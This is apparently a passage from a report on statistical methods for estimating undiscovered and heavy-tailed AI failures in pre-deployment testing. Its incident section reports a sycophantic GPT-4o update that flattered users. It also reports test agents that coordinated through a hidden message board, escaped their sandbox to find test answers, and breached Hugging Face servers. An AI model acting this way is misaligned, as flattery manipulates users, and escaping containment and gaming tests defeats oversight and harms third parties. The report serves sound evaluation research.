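If 1,000 tests have revealed 40 kinds of failure, and 12 of those appeared only once, the probability that the next test will reveal a new kind is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%. The evaluator can expect to find the next new kind after about 83 more tests.

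The estimate is rough when the counts are small. Its standard error is about √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)/*n*, where *f*₂ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly twice. If *f*₂ is 6, the true discovery probability is probably between 0.2% and 2.2%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a much weaker guarantee that holds whatever the underlying probabilities are. With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, it puts the estimate within 16 percentage points of the truth. Narrowing that margin to one point would take about 257,000 tests.

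These ranges assume that the evaluator decides the number of tests in advance. An evaluator who recalculates after every test and stops once the estimate looks low enough will tend to stop when it is too low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a bound on the discovery probability that is valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

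### How many kinds remain

The statistician Anne Chao showed in 1984 how to estimate the smallest number of kinds that testing is likely to have missed. Suppose every rare kind appears λ times on average in a set of tests this size. By the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, the number of kinds that appear once is then λ times the number that never appear, and the number that appear twice is λ/2 times the number that appear once. Eliminating λ gives the number that never appear:

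*f*₀ = *f*₁²/(2*f*₂)

In reality some rare kinds are rarer than others, and the rarest are the most likely to be missing from the results. The true number of unseen kinds is therefore, on average, at least as large as the estimate. In the example, 12²/(2 × 6) gives at least 12 unseen kinds, so the total is at least 52 and the 40 kinds found so far are at most 77% of it. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the method to music, also notes that the estimated share already found is a maximum because the estimate of what is missing is a minimum.

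The minimum can be far below the true number of unseen kinds. In the previous section's example, a model had ten common kinds of failure and 100 rare ones that each appeared in one test in 10,000. After 500 tests, an evaluator would typically have seen about five rare kinds once and none twice. The formula would then divide by zero, so the usual substitute is *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/2, which gives 10 unseen kinds when the true number is about 95. Good–Turing is much more accurate on the same data. It estimates a discovery probability of 1%, and the true figure is 0.95%.

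*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) proposes a correction for samples in which most kinds have appeared only once. The correction moves the estimate towards the midpoint between zero and the largest number considered possible, in effect replacing weak data with a neutral guess.

Evaluators can also forecast what a larger budget would find. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives this formula for the number of new kinds in *m* further tests:

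new kinds ≈ *f*₀ × [1 − (1 − *f*₁/(*nf*₀ + *f*₁))ᵐ]

With the figures above, another 1,000 tests would find about 7.6 new kinds and lower the discovery probability from 1.2% to about 0.4%. Because the formula uses Chao's minimum for *f*₀, it can underestimate how many new kinds a much longer run would find. Eriksson explains that reliable forecasts for runs many times longer than the original sample need extra assumptions about how rare the unseen kinds are.

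### Software testing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) extends the ecologists' methods into a general account of software testing. It treats each test input as a captured animal and the program behaviour that the input triggers as the animal's species. Böhme counts every distinct behaviour, harmless or not, so the estimates are informative even when testing has found no failures.

In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer ran for 12 hours on a widely used image library. It tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths through the code, but no crashes. Of those paths, 447 had come up only once, so the discovery probability was about 447 in 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. A crash would count as a new species, so the estimated chance that the next input causes a crash is at most 7 in a million.

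If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would put a much lower limit on the crash rate, about 0.05 per million inputs. But counting paths also indicates how much of the program remains unexplored. Chao's formula suggested that the fuzzer had found about 78% of the paths it could reach, which is a good reason to continue. After 24 hours the estimate was about 98%, and the expected wait for a new path had risen from a minute and a half to 15 minutes.

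Relying instead on the time since the last discovery would have misled the tester. After 12 hours, the latest new path had been found 18 minutes earlier, but after 24 hours it had been found only 31 seconds earlier, even though discovery had become ten times slower.

The estimates of the total were less steady. The 12-hour figures imply about 6,370 paths and the 24-hour figures about 5,200. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. Chao's estimate is meant to be a minimum, but at 12 hours it was probably higher than the true total. The 24-hour estimate was too low, since the fuzzer went on to find more paths than that.

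All these figures apply only to inputs that the same fuzzer could generate from the same starting files. They don't cover inputs that an attacker writes by hand. AI test generators have the same limit, as the office email example showed.

### Real use with too few tests

An evaluator may also want to know about situations that have had some tests, but too few. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measures the share of real use that falls in situations with fewer than τ examples in the data. If τ is 1, this share is the discovery probability.

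Suppose an assistant's use is 60% email, 25% calendars, 10% files and 5% payments, and the evaluator has run 500 tests on email, 300 on calendars, 3 on files and none on payments. If each category needs at least five tests, files and payments fall short, so the blind-spot mass is 15%. Even if the assistant rarely fails in the other 85% of its use, it could fail at any rate in that 15%.

Pal and colleagues tried the measure on motion sensors and hospital records. One dataset contained 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities, an average of about 140 per activity. When they divided the activities finely by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, 94.9% of the recordings fell in situations with fewer than five examples. The figure was also 94.9% for 275 hospital admissions grouped by main diagnosis.

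They interpret the match as evidence of a general pattern in machine learning, but the evidence is weak because the result depends on how finely they divide the situations. In another of their datasets, adding tilt and intensity increased the number of situations from 14 to 78 and raised the blind-spot mass, though the recordings were the same. They also used observed frequencies instead of Good–Turing estimates, so a situation missing from the data counted as 0% of use. An AI evaluator could partly avoid this by estimating each situation's share of use from a separate sample of real conversations and taking the counts from the tests.

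### What can distort the estimates

Good–Turing is just as sensitive to how evaluators sort failures. If the 12 kinds that appeared once are six kinds described in two ways each, merging the duplicates reduces both *f*₁ and the estimate of 1.2% to zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that leaving paraphrases as separate items inflates the estimate. Evaluators can choose the sorting rule before they see the results, then report the estimate for a coarser and a finer version of the rule.

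The tests must also be independent draws from a source that doesn't change. Eriksson observes that butterflies of one species cluster together, so it is more realistic to treat days of collecting as independent than individual butterflies. Failures can cluster by test template in the same way. Suppose an evaluator writes 40 templates with 25 variants each, and 12 kinds of failure each appear in several variants of a single template. If the evaluator counts by test, these failures add nothing to the estimate because none appeared exactly once. But each appeared in exactly one template, so counting by template gives an estimate of 12/40, or 0.3, new kinds of failure from the next template.

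Adaptive search tends to lower the estimate because it returns to known failures, so kinds of failure that had appeared only once appear again. Böhme found the estimates reasonably accurate for an adaptive fuzzer, but they missed sudden changes. In one case, code coverage was forecast to rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in five minutes, but it reached 83.3%. An evaluator can instead calculate the estimate from tests set aside for random exploration.

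The formula does not account for severity. The estimate would be 1.2% whether all 12 kinds were clumsy phrasing or one was an attempt to disable monitoring. The count also includes only failures that the judge recognises. Böhme gives the example of a fuzzer that triggers a successful attack but cannot identify it as one.

### Two failures without a test

The review of 210 benchmarks found that most safety benchmarks test only risks that somebody has already named. Two failures at OpenAI came from behaviours that people had named but no release or safety test measured.

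OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update that produced it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

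OpenAI had the good test results, the expert testers' doubts, and a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the model. It decided to trust the users. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work had not produced a test that new versions had to pass.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

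The other failure was the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they can find and exploit security flaws. They ran on isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. During training in May, agents had begun leaving notes for one another in Artifactory and found a way to reach the internet through it.

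On 8 July, agents taking the test got out again and looked for the answers. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and combined them with previously unknown security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

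OpenAI's staff had seen several warning signs:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
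| 5 July | Evidence that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory | Staff rebuilt the service and blocked known routes, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Staff stopped the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

ExploitGym tested whether models could break into software, but it didn't measure whether they would try to escape the test environment. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI did not write an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while taking a test until after the incident. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging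 Face breach* (2026).

Good–Turing estimates would have been a poor guide to either failure. Tests built around malicious users rarely create the ordinary personal conversations in which flattery does harm. In the breach, the runs were not independent, because agents passed discoveries to one another and one agent's success made others more likely to succeed.

### What could have caught them

Designing a test for a failure is easy after reading about it, so a fairer way to judge a safeguard is to check which failures a rule fixed in advance would have caught with the information available at the time, and how many false alarms it would have raised.

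One such rule is to reserve part of the budget for behaviours that are not on the list. Suppose an evaluator sets aside 100 of 1,000 tests for varied, ordinary use, and asks the people reading those conversations to report anything a developer would want to know. This raises the upper bounds for listed behaviours by only about 11%. The reserve has a 95% chance of including an unlisted behaviour that appears in 3% of conversations, but only a 10% chance if it appears in one in 1,000. If the behaviour is flattery, for example, and readers notice only one flattering reply in 20, the chance of finding it at the 3% rate is 14%.

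OpenAI had something like a reserve for GPT-4o in its experts' informal testing, which did produce a warning, but it had no rule for following up a vague concern. Delaying every release that seems slightly off to someone might be a bad policy, depending on how often experts feel the same way about harmless updates. A less drastic rule would be to use part of the reserve to find out what bothered them, for example through a blind comparison of 200 replies from the old and new models. Because some testers were worried about tone and style, this might well have exposed the flattery. OpenAI has since said that it will let such concerns block a launch even when the measurements look good.

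User reports helped to reveal the problem within days, but only after everyone had the new model. Earlier ratings had been misleading because people often like being agreed with. The small user trial was already a form of staged release, and the model passed it. A longer trial might have worked better if OpenAI had asked users open questions instead of relying on ratings and usage. One per cent of ChatGPT's users would have been 5 million people, so even if only one in 10,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 500 complaints. OpenAI now plans to let volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback.

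Neither method would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. The main model had no public users, and the first outside report came from the victim, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Developers could stage the testing itself, starting with a few isolated runs and expanding only after someone has read the records. But agents were more likely to use the message board when they had more computing for reasoning, so a small first stage with little computing could have looked reassuring.

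An open-ended reading of training records could have found the message board in May, and an internal team did notice it, but the response failed. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary published the same day that they "should have". The decision on 27 June is hard to judge without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is easier to criticise, because staff already had evidence of an administrator-level compromise. A rule could have kept tests off after any such compromise until someone had established what the agents were doing, without requiring anyone to foresee an attack on Hugging Face.

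OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since the company used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. OpenAI also plans audits for kinds of misbehaviour its existing tests don't cover.

Evaluators can check whether a reserve works, without relying on hindsight, by giving testers several older models, some with a known problem and some without, and not telling them which are which or what the problems were. The testers could use only the methods and rules in force when each model came out. The share of problems they found would indicate how useful the reserve is, and the number of sound models they flagged would indicate how prone it is to false alarms.

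## Recognising harms dominated by a few extreme failures

Good–Turing and Chao's formula don't account for how severe each failure is. This matters little if all failures do similar amounts of harm, but some risks are heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme failures can cause most of the harm. An evaluator could then find nearly every failure but miss those extreme ones.

### How the tail changes the total

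The simplest heavy-tailed model is the Pareto distribution. If every failure causes a loss of at least *m*, the chance that a loss *L* is larger than *x* is

P(*L* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α

so the chance is proportional to *x*^(−α). The exponent α determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. A loss ten times as large is 10^α times as rare, which is 1,000 times when α is 3 but only about 13 times when α is 1.1.

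The share of all harm that comes from the worst fraction *q* of failures follows in three steps:

1. The worst *q* begin at the loss *x*_q for which (*m*/*x*_q)^α = *q*, so *x*_q = *m* × *q*^(−1/α).
2. When α is above 1, Pareto losses above any threshold average α/(α − 1) times that threshold. The worst *q* therefore average *x*_q × α/(α − 1), and all losses together average *m* × α/(α − 1).
3. The share is *q* times the first average divided by the second, which simplifies to *q*^(1 − 1/α).

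This table applies the formulas to losses of at least $1,000.

| α | How much rarer a tenfold larger loss is | Share of harm from the worst 1% | Average loss | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 times | 4.6% | $1,500 | $7,000 |
| 2 | 100 times | 10% | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 22% | $3,000 | $65,000 |
| 1.1 | 13 times | 66% | $11,000 | $724,000 |
| 0.7 | 5 times | Undefined | Infinite | Infinite |

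The average becomes infinite once α falls to 1. At that point, losses between $10,000 and $100,000 are ten times as large as those between $1,000 and $10,000 but one-tenth as likely, so both groups add the same amount to the average. Each larger group adds that amount again, so the total grows without limit. Real losses are limited because the world contains only so much money and so many people. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) still defends these models because they often fit the data better. In practice, an infinite mean is a warning that the true average depends mostly on the size of the worst possible loss.

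The last column of the table shows what risk managers call the expected shortfall, the average of the losses beyond a chosen point. When α falls from 3 to 2, the average loss rises by only a third, but the expected shortfall almost triples. The expected shortfall is also harder to estimate, because the worst 1% of 1,000 recorded losses is only ten losses. If α is 1 or less, the true expected shortfall is infinite, but an estimate calculated from recorded losses will still be finite.

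### Why averages and counts mislead

At an α of 1.1, the true average in the table is $11,000. In half of all samples of 100 losses, no loss exceeds about $92,000, and the average loss in those samples is only about $4,000. Collecting more data improves the estimate very slowly. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) reports that with an α of about 1.13, an average needs 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve. Heavy tails also undermine Neyman allocation, which needs a finite variance. A Pareto distribution has a finite variance only if α is above 2.

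A count of failures can be just as misleading. Suppose a developer finds and fixes all of a model's failures except the worst 1%. This removes 95% of the harm if α is 3, but only 34% if α is 1.1.

Language models with the same error rate can differ in how bad their errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 models 10,000 factual questions and had AI judges score each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of the questions. Towards the top of the scale, errors became about 13 times as rare with each extra point of severity for Ministral, but only about 4.5 times as rare for DeepSeek. Small errors were also a poor guide to severe ones. When Wang used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones, the prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models.

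These scores don't establish that the harm is heavy-tailed. The scale stops at 4, nobody measured how much harm each point represents, and a pure power law was not the best fit for any of the models.

### Three checks for a heavy tail

Statisticians have several ways to check whether recorded losses have a heavy tail. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied three of them to deaths in 72 epidemics between 429 BC and 2020, and concluded that the average death toll might be infinite. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, replied that 72 epidemics were too few to establish whether it is. To show this, Corral simulated 72 epidemics from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. This distribution can produce very large values, but its average is always finite.

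**The largest loss as a share of the total** shrinks towards zero as losses accumulate, if the average is finite. The share stayed high in the epidemic data, but it did much the same in Corral's simulation, because it can take a very long time to shrink. In a small sample, the share can also be misleadingly low. If an agent has caused 100 losses of $1,000 each, the largest is 1% of the total. Another loss of $1 million would raise the share to 91%.

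A mean-excess plot shows, for each threshold *u*, the average amount by which losses above *u* exceed it. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, this average is *u*/(α − 1), so the plot is a rising straight line. For an exponential distribution, which has a much lighter tail, the plot is flat. The right-hand end of the plot depends on very few losses, so Cirillo and Taleb left out the last three points. Corral's log-normal data produced a similar rising pattern. Chen and Wang add that the check fails when the distribution's mean is infinite, because the mean excess then doesn't exist.

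**The Hill estimator.** This estimates α itself from the *k* largest losses, *X*₁ to *X*ₖ, using the next largest, *u*, as the cut-off:

α ≈ *k* / [ln(*X*₁/*u*) + ln(*X*₂/*u*) + … + ln(*X*ₖ/*u*)]

Suppose the five largest losses are $100,000, $40,000, $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000. With $10,000 as the cut-off, dividing each of the other four losses by it and taking natural logarithms gives 2.30, 1.39, 0.69 and 0.41. These add up to 4.79, so α is about 4/4.79 = 0.84. If the largest loss had been $40,000, the estimate would be 1.03. The estimated average is infinite when α is 1 or less, so changing this one loss changes the estimated average from infinite to finite.

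The standard error of the estimate is about α/√*k*. To distinguish an α of 1.1 from 1 with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 460 losses above the cut-off. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the largest 1–5% of the data, so the full record would need at least 9,000 losses.

Results also depend on the choice of cut-off. Corral obtained an α of 0.34 for epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths, but the estimate kept rising as the cut-off rose, as it would for log-normal data. In Wang's study of model errors, larger models had heavier tails when software chose a separate cut-off for each model, but lighter tails when Wang used a severity of 1.5 as the cut-off for all of them.

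Cirillo and Taleb's main estimate, from a method that accounts for the fact that deaths can't exceed the world's population, corresponds to an α of about 0.62. Its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 1.7, so their figures don't rule out a finite average. They reached the same conclusion after randomly changing every death toll by up to 20%, which addresses errors in old records but not the small number of epidemics.

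### Estimates from longer records

Other fields have recorded enough large losses to estimate α, though often barely enough. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities. Fukushima alone caused almost 60% of the total damage. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) combined insurance claims with a list of 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years, and found that events ten times as large were five to seven times as rare. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) gives estimates for climate disasters, which have much lighter tails.

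| Type of loss | Estimated α | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents since 1980 | About 0.55 | Wheatley and colleagues |
| Cyber losses | 0.6–0.7 | Studies cited by Chen and Wang |
| Large cyber events | About 0.7–0.85 | Calculated from Henderson and colleagues |
| Banks' operational losses | 0.7–1.2 | Study cited by Chen and Wang |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6–1.5 | Study cited by Chen and Wang |
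| Deaths in climate disasters | About 2.2 | *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* |
| Economic losses in climate disasters | About 2.8 | *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* |

Cyber losses are probably the closest comparison for AI agents. Carrier Management (2025) reports that 10,402 insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 ranged from under $1,000 to over $500 million. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021), the average malicious data breach cost $24.9 million, but the median was about $530,000. Most of the paper's Hill estimates were low enough to imply an infinite average. However, only 3,792 of the more than 132,000 events in its database had the necessary financial details, and the estimates could be wrong if companies disclose large losses more or less often than small ones.

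A field can become safer in most respects while its worst failures become more extreme, as happened with nuclear power. Wheatley and colleagues found that nuclear accidents became less frequent from the 1970s onwards. Among accidents costing at least $20 million, the median damage fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the largest losses became more extreme. They suggest that better safety measures may suppress small accidents but lead to occasional larger ones, although operators may also have begun to report more small accidents.

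Their work also shows how much an estimate of average harm can depend on the assumed worst case. If no accident can be worse than Fukushima, they put the expected damage at about $1.5 billion a year. If the worst possible accident is ten times as bad, their formula gives about $4 billion from the same accident record (the paper prints $5.5 billion).

### What AI incidents show so far

*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) concludes that there are too few AI catastrophes to estimate how losses cluster, so insurers have to borrow figures from events such as cloud outages. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) also takes its range of severities from cyber and software losses, and doesn't estimate how often AI agents would cause losses of that size.

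*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed insurance analysis of that year, found signs of a pattern like the nuclear one. It estimates that recorded AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. But the worst incidents seemed to be getting more expensive. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in Google's AI search results had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since brought wrongful death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues think each suit could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

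They describe these as signs of "thickening tails", and warn that losses could become heavy-tailed if nobody works to control the worst risks. The evidence for a change in the tail is weak, because the largest loss on record tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if α stays the same. Four times as many incidents would typically double the largest loss if α is 2, and increase it about 3.5 times if α is 1.1. Some of the examples are also unresolved lawsuits, so the eventual losses are unknown.

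### Signs that an evaluator can assess in advance

Without a record of losses, an evaluator can still ask whether a behaviour has features that would allow a failure to grow very large.

*Irreversibility* is the easiest to check. Someone can delete a bad email that an agent has drafted, but not one it has sent. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, sorts agents' actions into four classes: those with no outside effect, those that software can reverse automatically, those that people can reverse with effort or compensation, and those that nobody can reverse.

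*Copying or spread* can produce a Pareto tail directly. Suppose a malicious instruction spreads between AI agents, doubling the number affected every hour, and defenders have a 50% chance of stopping it before each doubling. The chance that it doubles *n* times is (1/2)ⁿ, and it then affects 2ⁿ agents. An outbreak twice as large is therefore half as likely, which corresponds to an α of 1. If the defenders have a 75% chance of stopping it each time, an outbreak twice as large is a quarter as likely, and α rises to 2. Better containment can make the tail lighter without making the first failure rarer. Trout and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated self-spreading instructions, but that none has yet caused a major loss.

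When many users share one model, a single flaw can harm them all at once. Suppose each of 1,000 companies has a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure. The expected total loss is $10 million. If the failures are independent, the total will almost never exceed $25 million. If one flaw in a shared model causes them all, there is a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure further up the supply chain. Bolivar reports a similar warning from a reinsurance broker in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

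Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Most application developers keep a second supplier ready, which helps when a model stops working but helps less when it keeps working and does something harmful that nobody notices.

Adversaries make extreme failures more likely because they look for the worst case. A user might trigger a one-in-a-million failure by accident, but an attacker who learns how to trigger it can do so repeatedly. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) separates attackers who want money from those who want to cause as much damage as possible. Suppose one attack in 1,000 is of the second kind and causes a catastrophe worse than any other attack. The average damage from the worst 0.1% of attacks then equals the damage from that catastrophe, regardless of how much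 the other 999 cause. The paper also argues that past incidents are a biased guide, because attackers who want money mostly avoid bringing down the whole system.

*Access to critical systems* determines how much a single failure can affect. A mistaken command does far more damage from an administrator's account than from an ordinary user's. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest cyber incidents that affected several organisations. Insiders or trusted outside companies caused or contributed to 34 of them, and those 34 accounted for 99% of the recorded losses. State-affiliated groups were behind only one in five incidents but 58% of the losses, which also fits the concern about adversaries. Because the study selected incidents for their size, it can't show how often trusted access or a state attacker leads only to a small loss.

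Nobody can yet check how well these features predict severe AI losses, because too few have occurred. The features are more useful for deciding which behaviours to examine more closely than for calculating a score. An assistant's overconfident advice to one person may have none of the five, but overconfident advice from a model to millions of investors has at least one, because the investors could all make the same mistake on the same day.

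### Whether the tail should determine the budget

Cirillo and Taleb argue that when a few extreme events cause most of the harm, risk managers should plan for those events and treat the average as mostly noise. They object to comparing deaths from epidemics with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, because one infection can cause thousands more, while a car crash doesn't spread that way. Their example is Dutch engineers, who designed dykes for the highest sea levels they could expect, not for the average.

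For risks that can spread through a whole system and threaten survival, Taleb and colleagues demand "evidence of no harm" before an activity goes ahead, instead of waiting for evidence of harm. They limit this demand to risks that multiply, because "there are frivolous risk claims" too. Navaie applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that safety research should set limits on the worst outcomes instead of reporting average performance. But Navaie doesn't think researchers can set a numerical target like aviation's one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, because AI lacks the accident data and its failure modes keep changing.

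The objection is that evaluators without tail data will invent it. Suppose someone guesses that a behaviour has a one-in-a-billion chance per use of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is then $10,000 per use, far more than for almost any harm that evaluators can measure. If the true chance is one in a trillion, the expected harm is only $10. No affordable number of tests could distinguish the two probabilities, so whoever makes the guess effectively decides how the budget is spent. Tests of common, measurable harms, such as bad medical advice, would lose funding.

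R-BED allows evaluators to consider extreme harm without guessing its probability. Srivastava would let them use an expected shortfall only where they can defend the loss distribution behind it. Otherwise, they write a stress scenario, a severe but plausible sequence of events with its assumptions listed, and ask whether the system and the organisation could withstand it. Every severe or irreversible harm needs at least one scenario, even if a safeguard already exists, and a low expected loss can't replace it. Without a scenario, the question stays unresolved and the system can't receive full approval.

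For the office assistant, a scenario might begin with a faulty update that makes all 2,000 copies delete old files on the same night. The copies share an account that can also delete the backups. The company would then ask whether it could stop the copies within an hour and restore the files within a day. If not, it can remove the assistant's access to the backups without first agreeing on how likely the faulty update is.

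Stress scenarios still involve some speculation, because someone has to decide what is plausible. A developer could choose mild scenarios, and an anxious evaluator could keep inventing severe ones. Without probabilities, the scenarios also can't show which of two safeguards to fund. Srivastava says nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions.

Cirillo and Taleb are right that averages are a poor guide to heavy-tailed harm, since this follows from the arithmetic. But evidence from epidemics can't establish whether a particular AI behaviour causes that kind of harm. An evaluator has better grounds for expecting it from an attack that spreads between agents than from every imaginable catastrophe. Even then, the need for caution doesn't automatically justify more tests, because a few thousand tests without a failure can't supply "evidence of no harm" when the failure might happen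 once in a million uses.

### Quotas, worst-case weighting and caps

An evaluator who suspects that a behaviour's harms have a heavy tail can reserve some tests for that behaviour, give it most of the budget, or limit how much harm a failure could do. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files once in 10,000 uses, and the evaluator can run 1,000 tests. Each incident costs at least $1,000, and the losses follow a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.1, so the average loss is $11,000.

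A minimum quota of 100 tests ensures that the behaviour gets some testing without requiring the evaluator to quantify the harm, but it gives only a 1% chance of seeing a deletion.

Worst-case weighting favours the behaviour with the most harmful plausible outcome. If 900 of the tests go to deletions, the chance of seeing a deletion rises to 8.6%. The evaluator then loses most of the tests for other behaviours and will still probably see no deletions. This rule makes more sense when stress conditions can make the failure much easier to trigger.

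The developer might instead cap the damage by restricting how many files the agent can delete in a day and keeping backups that it can't reach, so that no incident costs more than $100,000. Only about 0.6% of incidents would otherwise have cost more than that, but the cap lowers the average loss from $11,000 to about $4,700. It also makes the exact value of α less important. With the cap, the average loss is about $1,500 if α is 3 and $10,900 if α is 0.7. Without the cap, the average loss would be infinite if α is 0.7.

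The cap needs testing too, but this can take far fewer tests than waiting for a rare failure. The evaluator can order the agent to delete 10,000 files and check that the cap stops it. About 300 tests of ordinary use with no attempted mass deletion would put the chance of an attempt below 1%, and 300 successful tests of the cap would put its chance of failing below 1%. Together, these results would limit the chance of an uncontrolled deletion to about one in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence. It would take about 23,000 tests of ordinary use alone to show the same thing. This assumes that the cap works as well against real failures as against staged ones, which may not be true if an agent looks for ways round it.

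Srivastava would therefore credit a limit only if it works outside the model's control and evaluators have tested it under realistic conditions. Two safeguards may also share a weakness. If one fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, they will fail together 2% of the time if their failures are independent, but could do so up to 10% of the time if they are not. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got out through a service that their isolation depended on.

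A cap must also apply to total harm, because a limit of $100,000 per agent still allows $200 million of damage if 2,000 copies fail together. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers already limit their exposure to AI by excluding some losses and capping payouts, generally at tens of millions of dollars. This protects the insurer but leaves others to bear the rest of the loss.

Caps can restrict legitimate work, because an agent that can delete only ten files a day may be useless for clearing out an archive. They also work poorly for harms that a developer can't contain afterwards. Once a model has given someone workable instructions for a biological weapon, limiting the number of later answers can't undo that. The developer has to prevent the first such failure, so there is a stronger reason to spend heavily on tests that try to provoke it.

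## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in testing

Tests with no failures can still contain near misses. Suppose a model complies with one dangerous request once in 100 attempts and with another once in a million. An evaluator who tries each request once will probably see two refusals, although the model is 10,000 times as likely to comply with the first. Since 2024, researchers have developed ways to measure such differences in language models and to estimate the chance of failures that never appeared in testing.

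### From near misses to a forecast

The elicitation probability of a query, *p*, is the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. An evaluator can estimate *p* by sampling many replies and counting the failures. If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, the evaluator can instead calculate *p* from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which takes much less computation and works even when *p* is tiny.

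In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that uses the riskiest queries in a test set to predict the riskiest query in a much larger set. Anthropic compares it to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down. The method has five steps:

1. Draw test queries from the same source as real use, and estimate *p* for each.
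2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, but ψ can take any value, so extending a line of scores never predicts a probability above 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note how rare each one is. With 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of their rarity.
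5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use, and convert the predicted score back into a probability with *p* = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The line in step 4 says that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is *a*ψ + *b*. The slope *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer. For the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, that share is 1/*n*, so

log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

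−log *n* = *a*ψ + *b*

ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

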